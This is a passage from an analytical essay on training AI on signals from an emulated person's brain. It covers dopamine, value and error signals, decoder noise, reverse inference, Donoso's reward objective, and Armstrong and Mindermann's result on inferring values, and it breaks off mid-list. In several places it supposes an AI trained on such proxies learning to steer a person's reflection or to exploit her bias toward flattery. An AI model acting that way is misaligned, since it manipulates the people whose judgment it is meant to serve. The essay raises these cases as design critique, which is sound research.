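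In 1997, Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin drew a related distinction in economics between decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in someone's choices, and experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. They proposed measuring experienced utility by adding up the feeling from moment to moment. *Economic and social values in the brain* makes a similar distinction between the brain signals that accompany choosing, anticipating and receiving a reward.

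The two utilities can differ. In an experiment by Kahneman and other colleagues, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. They seem to have judged each trial largely by how it ended.

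Engineers could add up the discomfort in an emulation far more precisely than with any questionnaire. The total would be lower for the shorter cold-water trial, but the person would still ask for the longer one. The recording alone wouldn't show whether an AI should follow the total or the person's preference. The case for following the total, known as experienced utility, is good for cold water but much weaker when someone has decided that a painful conversation is worth having.

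### Error responses

The brain also reacts to mistakes. When somebody presses the wrong key in a fast task, electrodes on the scalp record a sharp negative wave within about a tenth of a second. In a classic 1993 experiment by William Gehring and colleagues, volunteers responded to a letter surrounded by distracting letters, and the wave after an error was larger when the instructions stressed accuracy over speed. So the size of the wave depends partly on how much the mistake matters to the person. Related responses occur when people get disappointing feedback or see another person or a machine make a mistake.

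Researchers have already used such responses to train simple robots. The responses are fast and automatic, and a person doesn't have to report anything. For answers in prose, they would probably work best for detecting mistakes. An error response could flag a wrong name or a tactless phrase, but it wouldn't distinguish a good answer from an excellent one, since neither contains an error. It also can't flag a mistake the woman doesn't notice.

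Error responses probably come from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, which Donoso describes as combining rewards, errors and conflict. A hard question with two defensible answers might therefore produce a similar signal to a mistake, and so might a correct but unexpected answer. An AI trained to keep this signal low would learn to write smooth, conventional prose and avoid difficult subjects. That failure is fairly mild compared with training an AI to be compulsive, so error responses are a more attractive choice than their narrow range suggests.

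### Hunger, mood and age

The same stimulus can produce a different signal on a different day. Schultz and colleagues write that a reward's value depends partly on the animal's internal state and past experience. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond less to an odour that predicts juice once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* explains that hunger and thirst increase both wanting and liking.

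Rats usually dislike an intensely salty taste, but they come to like it when they are short of salt. Sotala notes that they want it even before tasting it in that state. No amount of data from rats with enough salt would have predicted this without a model of what salt does for the body.

The decoder's input is therefore $s(x, h)$, the brain activity that an answer $x$ produces when the woman is in state $h$, rather than simply $s(x)$. A single low reading could mean that the answer is poor or that she is hungry. The animal evidence concerns food, but mood and fatigue could easily affect her response to prose in the same way. Age also changes responses, but more slowly. An emulation starts from the brain as it was at the time of the scan, and a woman scanned at thirty may not react to an answer about dying parents as she would at sixty.

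Snapshots let engineers hold $h$ fixed while they compare answers, but the engineers must also choose its value. An emulation's builders decide how hungry it is, because it has no stomach unless they simulate one. The choice of $h$ can change which answer scores higher. Suppose she gives a detailed answer 0.8 and a brief, gentle one 0.6 when she is rested, but 0.2 and 0.7 when she is tired.

| Share of runs in which she is rested | Detailed answer | Gentle answer |
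|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.61 |

The recording doesn't contain the right share, and it isn't obvious that engineers should average the difference away. A tired reader may be better off with the brief answer, just as a salt-starved rat is better off with salt, whereas a bad mood might just make her unfair. To tell these cases apart, somebody would have to ask which of her reactions she stands by.

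### Approval after reflection

Her reflective approval, meaning what she stands by, is the closest of the five candidates to what the proposal is meant to capture. It is also the hardest to find in a brain.

In the closest experiment, published in 2009, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters who had rated snacks for taste and health and then had to choose what to eat. Activity in the vmPFC reflected both taste and health in dieters who showed self-control, but only taste in the others. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobes, was more active when dieters used self-control, and it appeared to adjust the value signal.

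So a second thought can change vmPFC activity, which gives some hope for reading considered judgments there. But the dieters' second thoughts took a few seconds and concerned one consideration they already had in mind. Deciding what to tell a dying man could involve dozens of considerations, including some the woman hasn't thought of yet.

Once an emulated person has made up her mind, some pattern in her brain must encode the verdict, because she can state it. Finding that pattern would help if she were lying, but otherwise engineers could just ask her. It would be far more useful to find a compact pattern that appears in the first minute and already encodes the verdict she would reach after a week.

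There is good reason to doubt that one exists. Hayden and Niv describe the view of the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic that people construct many preferences when asked for them, instead of looking them up. If that applies here, her verdict isn't stored anywhere while she first reads the answer. It might depend on a memory of her own mother's illness that comes back to her on the third day. A decoder could still predict her verdict, much as a friend might, but it wouldn't be reading one she had already reached. The prediction would be least reliable when reflection turned up something new, which is when reflection is most valuable.

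Alternatively, engineers could run the emulated person's deliberation to its end many times from the same snapshot. If nearly all the runs reached the same verdict, engineers could treat it as hers. If the verdict depended on what she happened to read first, she would have no single judgment for a signal to match, and an accurate record would have to show how the verdicts split.

Somebody also has to decide when she has reflected enough. Her verdict after a week may differ from her verdict after an hour, and after a year she might have changed in ways she would not endorse today. An AI trained on her final verdict would learn to write answers that hold up under long reflection, but it could also learn to steer that reflection, since she starts from what the AI wrote.

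Even so, reflective approval seems to be the best target, with the faster signals used only as early clues to it. All of these signals can shift with her state, so the table lists only the failures specific to each.

| Signal | What an AI trained on it would learn to produce | Main failure | What an emulation could do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine prediction errors | Pleasant surprises, with low expectations to set them up | Ranks a mediocre surprise above an excellent result that she expected; may track wanting without liking | Start each comparison from one snapshot and add up the errors |
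| Value signals in vmPFC and orbitofrontal cortex | Whatever she would pick from the options in front of her | May depend on the alternatives, or partly track attention | Change the alternatives and hold everything else fixed |
| Affect | Comfort | Penalises painful answers that she would endorse | Measure the feeling exactly, which leaves the failure in place |
| Error responses | Smooth, conventional answers | Misses flaws that she doesn't notice; can't rank good answers | Separate error from conflict and surprise, if different neurons carry them |
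| Reflective approval | Answers that survive long thought, or that steer it | May have no early signature; different runs may disagree | Run her to the end many times and compare the verdicts |

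## Decoding the signal and training on it

Suppose the engineers have chosen a signal. They record the woman's brain while she reads a batch of answers, label each recording "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and fit a decoder that predicts the labels from her brain activity. They test the decoder on recordings they held back, fit a reward model that predicts the decoder's output, and train the AI on those predictions.

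The experiments so far have mostly trained simulated robots, using brain signals recorded from living people with scalp electrodes or infrared light. An emulation would solve the problems caused by poor recordings, but not those caused by the labels.

### Labelling the recordings

The experiment closest to the proposal used pictures instead of prose. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, recorded ten people as each judged 130 AI-generated images. Participants wore a 64-channel EEG cap, read a prompt for five seconds, looked at the resulting image for three, and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". The decoder received the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the press, which excluded most of the activity involved in moving a finger. The best decoder, pretrained on a large collection of other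 people's EEG, matched the button press 80.68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is a good result for electrodes on the scalp, but it applies to the easy cases. Participants rated every image twice in a row. The researchers needed stable labels, so they reasonably dropped the trials where the two ratings disagreed, because mixed feelings don't produce a clear signal. But someone with a settled opinion can report it perfectly well by pressing a button. A recording is more useful when she is torn, as the woman was when she found an answer kind and a little cowardly.

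There is also a circularity here. Zhang and colleagues' labels came from the button, so a perfect decoder would have reproduced the button press slightly early. More generally, suppose that a rating $J$ is made up of the woman's real valuation $v$, a consistent bias $b$ (a soft spot for flattery, say) and random carelessness $\varepsilon$ that averages zero and has nothing to do with her brain activity $s$. A decoder fitted to enough ratings by least squares approaches

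$$d(s) = E[J \mid s] = E[v \mid s] + E[b \mid s]$$

A decoder trained to predict an emulated person's satisfaction ratings from her brain activity can be more accurate than the ratings themselves, because her random mistakes average out. If she presses the wrong button one time in ten, the nine correct ratings outweigh the wrong one. But averaging doesn't remove consistent bias. If flattery raises her ratings and also changes the recorded activity, the decoder will learn to count that change as satisfaction.

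The bias does no harm, however, if it is unrelated to the recorded activity, because $E[b \mid s]$ is then the same for every answer. Politeness might work like this if she forms an honest reaction first and softens it only when she picks a number. Engineers could then record the reaction before she softens it. But they would have to know where in her brain the softening happens, and politeness also depends on what she is reading, so it may well be related to the earlier activity.

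Engineers can label recordings with facts about the world instead of ratings. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), Santaniello, Russell and colleagues used fNIRS to record 25 people who watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander or the game *Flappy Bird*. In the watching tasks, a program played well until a random moment, then played badly. The researchers labelled everything after that moment as bad play, whatever the viewer thought of it. For finer labels, they measured how far each action was from the actions that ten near-optimal players would have chosen.

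This removes rating errors and works where there is a fact to record. For the question about the dying father, somebody would have to decide which answers were good before the woman read them. An engineer who could do that reliably could train the AI on those decisions without using data from her brain.

### What activity in a region proves

Neuroscience findings alone may not be enough to replace labels. Even if the vmPFC is active when people value things, activity there doesn't prove that the woman values what she is reading. Neuroscientists call inferring a mental state from brain activity a reverse inference, because the experiments start with the mental state and measure the activity. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* gives the example of anxiety. An experiment might find a pattern of activity that appears when people report being anxious, but the pattern proves that somebody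 is anxious only if nothing else produces it.

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, analysed the problem with Bayes' rule. For the woman it would read

$$P(\text{approval} \mid \text{activity}) = \frac{P(\text{activity} \mid \text{approval})\,P(\text{approval})}{P(\text{activity})}$$

Suppose she approves of half the answers, and the region is active 80% of the time when she does. If it is active only 10% of the time when she doesn't, then seeing it active raises the probability of approval from 50% to 89%. If it is active 60% of the time when she doesn't, the probability rises only to 57%. The two cases differ in how selective the region is, but a typical experiment sets out to measure the 80%, which is the same in both. Poldrack concluded that reverse inferences aren't logically valid but do provide some evidence, and that a lack of selectivity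 limits how much.

Activity in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, can reflect several different processes, and studies of decision making link it more often to negative emotions than to positive ones. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists pointed this out in a letter replying to a 2011 *New York Times* article, which had used brain scans showing insula activity to argue that people literally love their iPhones. If a company had trained an AI to increase its customers' insula activity, the AI might have made them miserable.

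The candidates for a reward signal have the same weakness, which is that activity in a brain region may not identify a single mental state. *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts how researchers used to read activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict, until others showed that effort alone produces it too. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf (2021) asks what would justify concluding from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex that a person is in pain and not feeling something else. That question is still open, which is a problem because engineers might want to use this region to measure value.

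None of this rules out reverse inference. A decoder that uses a pattern across thousands of neurons can be far more selective than one region's overall activity. Its accuracy on recordings not used to train it directly estimates how reliable it is, but only in situations like those in the test.

### Checking by changing the brain

Engineers could check whether the activity a decoder reads affects the woman's judgment by silencing that activity or copying it from one run of the emulation into another. Suppose she likes a comforting answer about the father and dislikes an honest one. The engineers could give her the comforting answer and record the activity the decoder reads. Then they could reload the same snapshot, give her the honest answer, and replace the corresponding activity with the recording while the rest of her brain runs as usual.

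If she now likes the honest answer, the pattern contributes to her evaluation. If she still dislikes it, the decoder may have been reading something that merely accompanies approval. The engineers would also need to overwrite unrelated patterns of the same size, because any large disturbance might change what she says. AI researchers often run this kind of test on artificial neural networks and call it activation patching.

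A negative result can mislead because a second circuit might do the same job and make up for the change. A positive result can also mislead, since the pattern might control what she says without affecting what she thinks. Engineers could check for this by looking at which answer she would send to a friend, which one she goes back to, and what she says about both the next day.

A craving would pass all of these tests, because changing a craving changes what someone chooses. Overwriting a pattern can show that it influences her judgment, but the engineers would have to ask her to learn whether she would want it to.

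### Whether a decoder carries over

Decoders usually do much worse on data unlike their training data. Santaniello and colleagues got their best results when people watched the robot. They measured performance by F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that accounts for both missed failures and false alarms. The decoder for telling good play from bad scored 0.72 on new recordings from the same people, but only 0.54 on new people, where chance was 0.50. Adding a fifth of the new person's data to the training raised the score to 0.57.

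The drop was even bigger with the finer labels. Within the same group of people, the decoders accounted for about 80% of the variation in how bad the play was. For new people, they accounted for 1% at best, or 23% after the researchers added 30% of the new person's data to the training set. Some of the drop may come from the way the researchers cut the recordings into windows of five to seven seconds that began every second or two, which made neighbouring windows nearly identical. If neighbouring windows were split between the training and test data, the high scores partly reflect memorisation.

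*Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* argued in 2017 that highly accurate decoders usually work in only one setting, with little evidence that they will transfer to another laboratory, experimental design or group of people. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still found that performance was limited without calibrating to each person.

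An emulation would solve part of this problem. Engineers could collect as many recordings from the woman as they could pay to run, so they wouldn't need a decoder that worked on strangers. But the AI would then learn only her reactions, and drawing on a hundred people might require a hundred decoders. The decoder would also have to work on topics outside the labelled batch and on the unusual new kinds of answer an AI produces during training. More recordings of the same kind of answer would not help with that.

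### Predicting the signal for new answers

The reward model has to predict the brain signal from the text alone when it scores an answer that the woman never reads. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a similar model for driving in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*. They analysed EEG recordings from 20 people who drove in a virtual-reality simulator behind a car that braked without warning. A surprise like this tends to produce a positive peak in the EEG, called the P3, about 300 to 500 milliseconds later. They trained a small neural network to predict from the view of the road whether the peak would be large, and it was right 82% of the time.

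After that, the network could score each moment of simulated driving without anyone wearing electrodes. A driving program learned from these scores and from ordinary penalties for crashing and standing still. It got a driving score of 79 out of 100 on the braking task. A program trained with RLHF, for which three people had spent about ten hours comparing pairs of video clips, got 66. Both driving scores had standard deviations above 30, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

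The reward also relies on a reverse inference, because it treats a large P3 as a sign of disapproval. Zhuang and colleagues gave the predicted peak a negative weight, so the program learned to avoid scenes that would cause it. But a large P3 goes with surprise and mental effort, not with disapproval as such. Avoiding whatever startles drivers makes sense on the road, but the same rule applied to prose would penalise an answer that made the woman see the question in a new way. The designers chose to count the peak against the driver, and no measurement settled that choice.

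### Donoso's objective

Donoso's "reinforcement learning from human brain", first posted in January 2026, adds one term to the quantity that RLHF maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) + \alpha B(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer to it.

- $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the AI, as it currently stands, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training changes $\pi$.
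- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from a dataset and over the answers that the AI writes to them.
- $r(x,y)$ is the score from an ordinary reward model.
- $B(x,y)$ is a single number that engineers derive from valuation activity, for example in the vmPFC, and rescale to a standard range.
- $\alpha$ sets how much the brain signal counts.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the AI as it was before this stage of training. The logarithm is positive for answers that the AI has become more likely to give, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for that.

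Suppose the honest answer about the father has $r = 1.0$ and $B = -0.5$, because the woman rates it highly but it hurts to read. A comforting answer has $r = 0.8$ and $B = 0.5$. Leaving the penalty aside, the honest answer scores higher when $\alpha$ is below 0.2, and the comforting one scores higher when it is above 0.2. So $\alpha$ determines which answer scores higher when her judgment and her brain signal disagree, which is the case the proposal is about, but the value of $\alpha$ can't be read from the recording.

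The last term keeps the AI from drifting too far from where it started. If it becomes twice as likely to give some answer, that answer loses $\beta \ln 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. With this penalty, the best possible $\pi$ has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) + \alpha B(x,y))/\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, raising $B$ by one unit multiplies an answer's relative odds by $e^2$, or about 7. Halving $\beta$ raises that factor to about 55. An answer whose $B$ is too high by mistake gets the same boost.

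Donoso allows $B$ to be either measured or predicted. Measuring it would mean showing someone every answer the AI produces in training, which is infeasible with a living volunteer but conceivable with an emulation, if the computing is cheap enough. Predicting it turns $B$ into a second reward model, which tends to go wrong on unfamiliar answers just as the first does. For early experiments, Donoso suggests generating synthetic recordings with existing models that predict brain activity, but he concedes that these models' training data may not cover the valuation signals he wants.

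He lists other ways to use brain data. Engineers could treat signs of negative feeling as a penalty, or use signs of surprise to choose which answers to examine more closely. They could train the reward model to predict brain signals alongside ratings, in the hope of making it more robust. With eye tracking, they could match the signal to the passage somebody was reading and reward parts of an answer separately.

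Another of his suggestions is to weight each rating by how confident the person's brain activity suggests she is. In the simplest version, each choice would have a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and engineers would fit the reward model by minimising

$$-\sum_i c_i \log P(\text{choice}_i)$$

A choice with $c_i = 0.9$ would then count three times as much as one with $c_i = 0.3$. Weighting by confidence seems the safest option, because the brain signal never reverses the woman's choice, and a poor confidence decoder would mainly waste data. It can still distort the result, since people may well be most confident about answers that flatter them.

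All of this is theory. Donoso writes that he isn't trying to show that any particular algorithm works, and that nobody yet knows how much brain data would be needed or how badly a model might overfit to a few people's brains. He works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne, so he presumably has an interest in brain data being useful.

### What training on brain signals has achieved

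Robots have been learning from people's error responses for more than fifteen years. Donoso traces the idea to work by Iturrate and colleagues in 2010, which used reward and error signals from EEG. The early tasks were simple, such as navigating a maze, and the systems usually treated the error response as a yes-or-no signal that something was wrong. Many of them also needed a person to wear electrodes for as long as the robot was running.

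*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) replaced the alarm with a probability. A decoder estimated the chance $p$ that a viewer's EEG contained an error response, and a simulated robot arm learning to move a can past obstacles received $1 - p$ as part of its reward. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time. An arm rewarded only for finishing the task and penalized for collisions never succeeded, while one with a carefully designed reward for following an ideal path succeeded 54% of the time.

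However, nobody watched the arm during training. Kim replayed EEG from an older experiment in which 12 people had watched a different robot. The decoder's labels marked whether that robot had made a mistake, not whether the viewer minded. The result is therefore good evidence that a noisy error signal can teach a robot a task, but it provides no evidence that the signal captured the viewers' preferences.

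*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) reports a similar experiment that used the same recordings and varied the weight $\alpha$ on the brain signal.

| Weight on the brain signal | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
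| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

Giving the brain signal a small weight $\alpha$ improved the arm's performance, but too large a weight made it worse than using no brain signal at all. Kim and colleagues think a high weight amplified the noise and made the arm overcautious. That would fit the low number of collisions, although all these figures varied widely between runs. In Kim's thesis, the best weight was 0.7, the highest tested. The two experiments differ in details such as how they centred the reward, but they use the same recordings and nearly the same task. If the best $\alpha$ can differ this much between two such similar robot experiments, an engineer should not expect to guess it for a language model.

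Where the signal enters the learning process also matters. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used fNIRS recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot to pick up and place a cube. Their decoders scored an F1 of 0.67 to 0.72 when classifying actions as good or bad, but only 0.47 to 0.50 when classifying them into three grades. The researchers tried the decoded signal in three places: the reward for an action, the action's value (the robot's running estimate of the total reward that will follow it), and the priority that sets how often the robot relearns from a stored experience.

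Adjusting the action values helped most, adjusting the priorities helped a little, and adjusting the reward made almost no difference. This counts somewhat against Donoso's formula, which puts the brain signal in the reward, but Kim and colleagues also put it there and saw a benefit. A robot that relearns from stored experience is also very different from a language model in preference tuning.

Santaniello and colleagues then scrambled some of the decoder's output. The benefit shrank as they scrambled more, so the robot was using information from the decoder. But the decoder had learned to predict how close each action was to near-optimal play, which the team acknowledge may not match what the participants thought. The labels originally came from near-optimal players, and the decoder made many mistakes in predicting them from brain activity, so giving the robot the original labels would presumably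 have worked better.

Zhang and colleagues did use people's own opinions. If the decoder judged that somebody was unsatisfied, a language model looked at the image, rewrote the prompt and had the generator try again, up to five times. This process didn't change any of the models' weights. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that people called satisfactory rose from 65% to 92%.

The comparison is only with the first image, however. A language model that can detect flaws in an image and gets five attempts to fix them would probably improve the image even without EEG. To show that the EEG helped, the researchers would need to compare the system with one that rewrote at random, or one that always rewrote five times. Comparing it with a button would show whether the EEG was worth using for people who can press one. Zhang and colleagues designed the system for people who can't, such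 as patients with severe motor disease, and for them it might be worthwhile even if it worked much less well than a button.

### What noise costs

A decoder that is right 80% of the time sounds nearly good enough. Suppose engineers want to know which of two versions of an AI the woman prefers. Answers from version A would satisfy her 70% of the time, and answers from version B 60%. The decoder is right 80% of the time whether or not she is satisfied, and its errors are independent of each other. If she is satisfied with a share $p$ of the answers, the decoder reports a share

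$$0.8p + 0.2(1 - p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

This comes to 0.62 for version A and 0.56 for version B, so a gap of ten points has shrunk to six. With $n$ readings of each version, the standard error of the difference between two shares $q_A$ and $q_B$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q_A(1-q_A) + q_B(1-q_B)}{n}}$$

The engineers need about 535 decoded readings of each version for the gap to equal two standard errors. If they asked her and she answered truthfully, they would need 180 answers for each. With these numbers, the measured gap would still fall short of two standard errors about half the time by chance. An 80% chance of reaching that threshold takes roughly twice as many readings or answers. The engineers can correct the shares by working the formula backwards, but that magnifies the noise along with the gap, so it doesn't reduce the number of readings needed.

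| Accuracy of the decoder | Readings needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 180 |
| 90% | about 290 |
| 80% | about 535 |
| 70% | about 1,230 |
| 60% | about 4,980 |

Whether 535 readings are worth taking depends on what they replace. If the woman takes a minute to read an answer and a few seconds to rate it, asking her clearly takes less of her running time. But if the decoder could predict from that minute of reading, with 80% accuracy, what she would conclude after an hour's discussion, 535 minutes of her running time would replace about 11,000 minutes. Nobody has shown that a decoder can do this.

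The readings also have to be separate pieces of evidence. If the emulation is deterministic, running her from the same snapshot with the same answer will produce the same activity and the same decoder error every time, so 535 runs would give the engineers no more evidence than one. They would need new answers or new snapshots to learn more. If the emulation includes randomness, they could also change the random numbers, which would average out the chance variation in her reactions but not an error the decoder makes whenever she reads that answer.

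Independent errors are an optimistic assumption. Suppose version A is more honest, and its answers sometimes hurt her. She is satisfied with 70% of them, but the decoder sometimes misclassifies the hurt as dissatisfaction. It recognises her satisfaction with A's answers only 70% of the time and her dissatisfaction 90% of the time. Its reported share for A is then $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.52$, which is below the 0.56 for version B. The decoder is still right about 76% of A's answers and 80% of B's, so the engineers would be unlikely to notice the problem from its accuracy. More readings would only make them surer that she prefers the version she likes less. The easiest way to catch the mistake would be to ask her about a few dozen answers from each version.

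## Inferring a person's values from a complete brain model

A recording of the woman's first minute with an answer shows how she reacted to that answer. If engineers had her whole brain as a program, they could try to work out what she values in general and use that to judge answers she has never seen. They would have to separate what she wants from how well she pursues it, because her behaviour depends on both. Her behaviour alone isn't enough to separate them, and it isn't clear how much the brain model would help.

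### Any values can explain any behaviour

Sotala describes a game called Less Is More, in which a child points at a tray of five treats or a tray of two and then receives the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five even though they understand the rule, so they get two. The obvious explanation is that they want more treats and can't stop themselves from pointing at the larger tray, but someone who assumed that their choices reflected their preferences would conclude that they prefer fewer.

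In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone doesn't favour the obvious explanation. They use three mathematical objects to describe a person.

- The policy $\pi$ is everything the person would do in every situation.
- The reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it.
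- The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the person's intelligence, and also every bias and mistake.

An explanation of the person is a pair $(p, R)$ that produces the right behaviour:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The trouble is that every reward function passes this test with some planner. To see why, take a planner that ignores $R$ and outputs $\pi$ regardless. That proof looks like a cheat, but there is a less artificial version. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ does with its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

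$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

So for every explanation of someone's behaviour, another fits equally well but attributes the opposite values to them. Suppose the child also plays an ordinary version of the game, in which she gets the tray she points at, and she again points at the tray with five.

| Game | What she does | If she likes treats | If she dislikes treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets the tray she points at | Points at five, gets five | She chose well | She blundered |
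| She gets the other tray | Points at five, gets two | She blundered | She chose well |

In the first explanation, $R$ counts treats, and $p$ gets as many as possible in the ordinary game and as few as possible in the reversed one. The second explanation negates both $R$ and $p$. A third game wouldn't help, because both explanations would fit whatever she did, as a success under one and a failure under the other. Asking her wouldn't help either, since $\pi$ includes what she says. It also includes bursting into tears when she gets two treats, but reading the tears as disappointment is itself an assumption.

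Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer perfect knowledge of the person's policy $\pi$ from the start, so the problem isn't a shortage of data. Not knowing which reward function is correct can also lead to large losses. Suppose an AI can give a child anything from zero to ten treats, and it gives her eight. That is two short of the best outcome if she likes treats, and eight short if she dislikes them. The two shortfalls always add up to ten, so one of them is at least five. More generally, any course of action falls short by at least half the worst possible amount under some reward function, as Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for a similar problem.

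### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists deal with a similar problem all the time. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and the usual remedy is to prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann try the same remedy here, measuring the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Unfortunately, three absurd explanations are among the shortest:

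- She values nothing, and just does what she does.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- She values doing anything else, and always fails.

Any explanation has to reproduce $\pi$, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. The absurd explanations each add only a few lines to that program. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how big those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of a shopper's behavior would have to divide each price into a part that reflects taste and a part that reflects the social security number.

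Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that sensible explanations are longer as a conjecture. They support it with evidence that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, both across cultures and with their own earlier judgments. Program length also depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make any explanation short. But the reversed explanation is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Turning $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$ takes two minus signs, so the two explanations are about equally long in any ordinary language, and we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

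Values may still be knowable. Every day, people judge what others want and where others went wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about values and rationality that they didn't get from observation.

Ordinary preference training also relies on an assumption about how people's choices relate to their values. The formula that links a reward model's scores to people's choices assumes that people pick the better answer more often than not, and that their mistakes are random. Few people would object to this assumption, and it is enough to rule out the reversed explanation, in which people consistently choose the opposite of what they value. But it also treats any consistent mistake, such as favoring answers that flatter them, as a value.

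### Whether seeing the mechanism helps

The theorem is about behaviour, but an emulation would show the whole mechanism. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which seeing the mechanism seems to help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two missing tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold or call, and she calls.

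Perhaps she wants the money, and has worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, and takes his confidence to mean that he has them. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Her algorithm would reveal which goal she has. If she wants the money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. If she wants Bob to win, it estimates her chance from his manner and calls if the chance is below a half.

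This works only if the variable called "chance of winning" is her chance of winning, and variables in a brain have no names. Without the names, we know only that the second algorithm computes a number $X$ from Bob's manner and calls when $X$ is below 0.5. If $X$ is her chance of winning, she wants to lose. But if $X$ is her chance of losing, she wants to win and thinks that confident players are bluffing. With an emulation, engineers could rerun the hand and show her Bob's cards. For most purposes, her choice would then be enough to tell whether she wants to win, assuming that she acts sensibly once she knows the facts.

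*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) generalises the point by distinguishing three levels of access to an agent. Black-box access gives what the agent would do in any situation, and white-box access gives its algorithm. Structured white-box access adds labels that identify which parts are beliefs, which are preferences and which choose actions. An emulation would provide white-box access without these labels. Armstrong draws an agent as a diagram of connected modules and shows that swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" leaves the diagram unchanged. One could also shrink both modules to wires and label everything else "action selector". This labelling is even simpler, because it has fewer boundaries to specify, and it amounts to the absurd explanation that the person values nothing.

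To attach the right labels, engineers would need assumptions, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting mean anger. A few of these may be enough for an AI to work out the rest, but values, beliefs and biases may be so tangled together that even a long list of examples won't separate them. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises Armstrong's agenda as starting from small comparisons ("A is better than B"), each tied to how the person pictured the situation at the time. The agenda then combines these comparisons, starting with the person's most abstract preferences about preferences.

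Readers of Armstrong's essay raised two opposing objections. The first was that a brain might have no part to label as a preference, because preferences might be a summary that observers compute from many parts of the system. Hayden and Niv's doubts about whether the brain stores values at all make this more plausible.

The other objection was that separating goals from everything else often makes a description shorter. When hockey teams change ends for the second period, a description that lists each team's goal separately needs only a small correction, while a description of every player's movements has to be rewritten. Simplicity might therefore favour the sensible explanation. Armstrong replied that the separation might be simple only for a mind that already understands people, and that researchers should investigate this empirically.

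The hockey argument seems right about where engineers should look for a person's goals. If changing one variable reorganises the person's behaviour in hundreds of situations, that variable is a good candidate for a goal, and an emulation would make it easy to search for such variables. The argument doesn't establish whether the person wants an outcome or wants to avoid it, since a team that always shoots at the north net could in principle be trying to miss. The assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want resolves this ambiguity.

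Assuming that a person is fairly competent doesn't settle what she values in the cases that would make reading her brain worthwhile. Suppose a woman is judging possible answers to a question about a dying father, and engineers find a circuit that lowers her opinion of the honest answer. When they silence the circuit, she prefers that answer. They could call the circuit compassion and count its influence among her values, or call it squeamishness and subtract its influence. Both labels predict the same recordings and the same result from silencing the circuit, and both are consistent with her being fairly competent. The natural next step is to find out which label she would choose herself.

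### Ku's construction

June Ku's proposal relies on the person's own standards for deciding what to value. Ku (2019) introduces it in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* as a program for a computer with unlimited processing power, and she outlines how it works in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*.

1. **Build a causal model of the world and the brain.** The model specifies which parts directly affect which others, so it predicts what would happen if somebody intervened as well as what normally happens.

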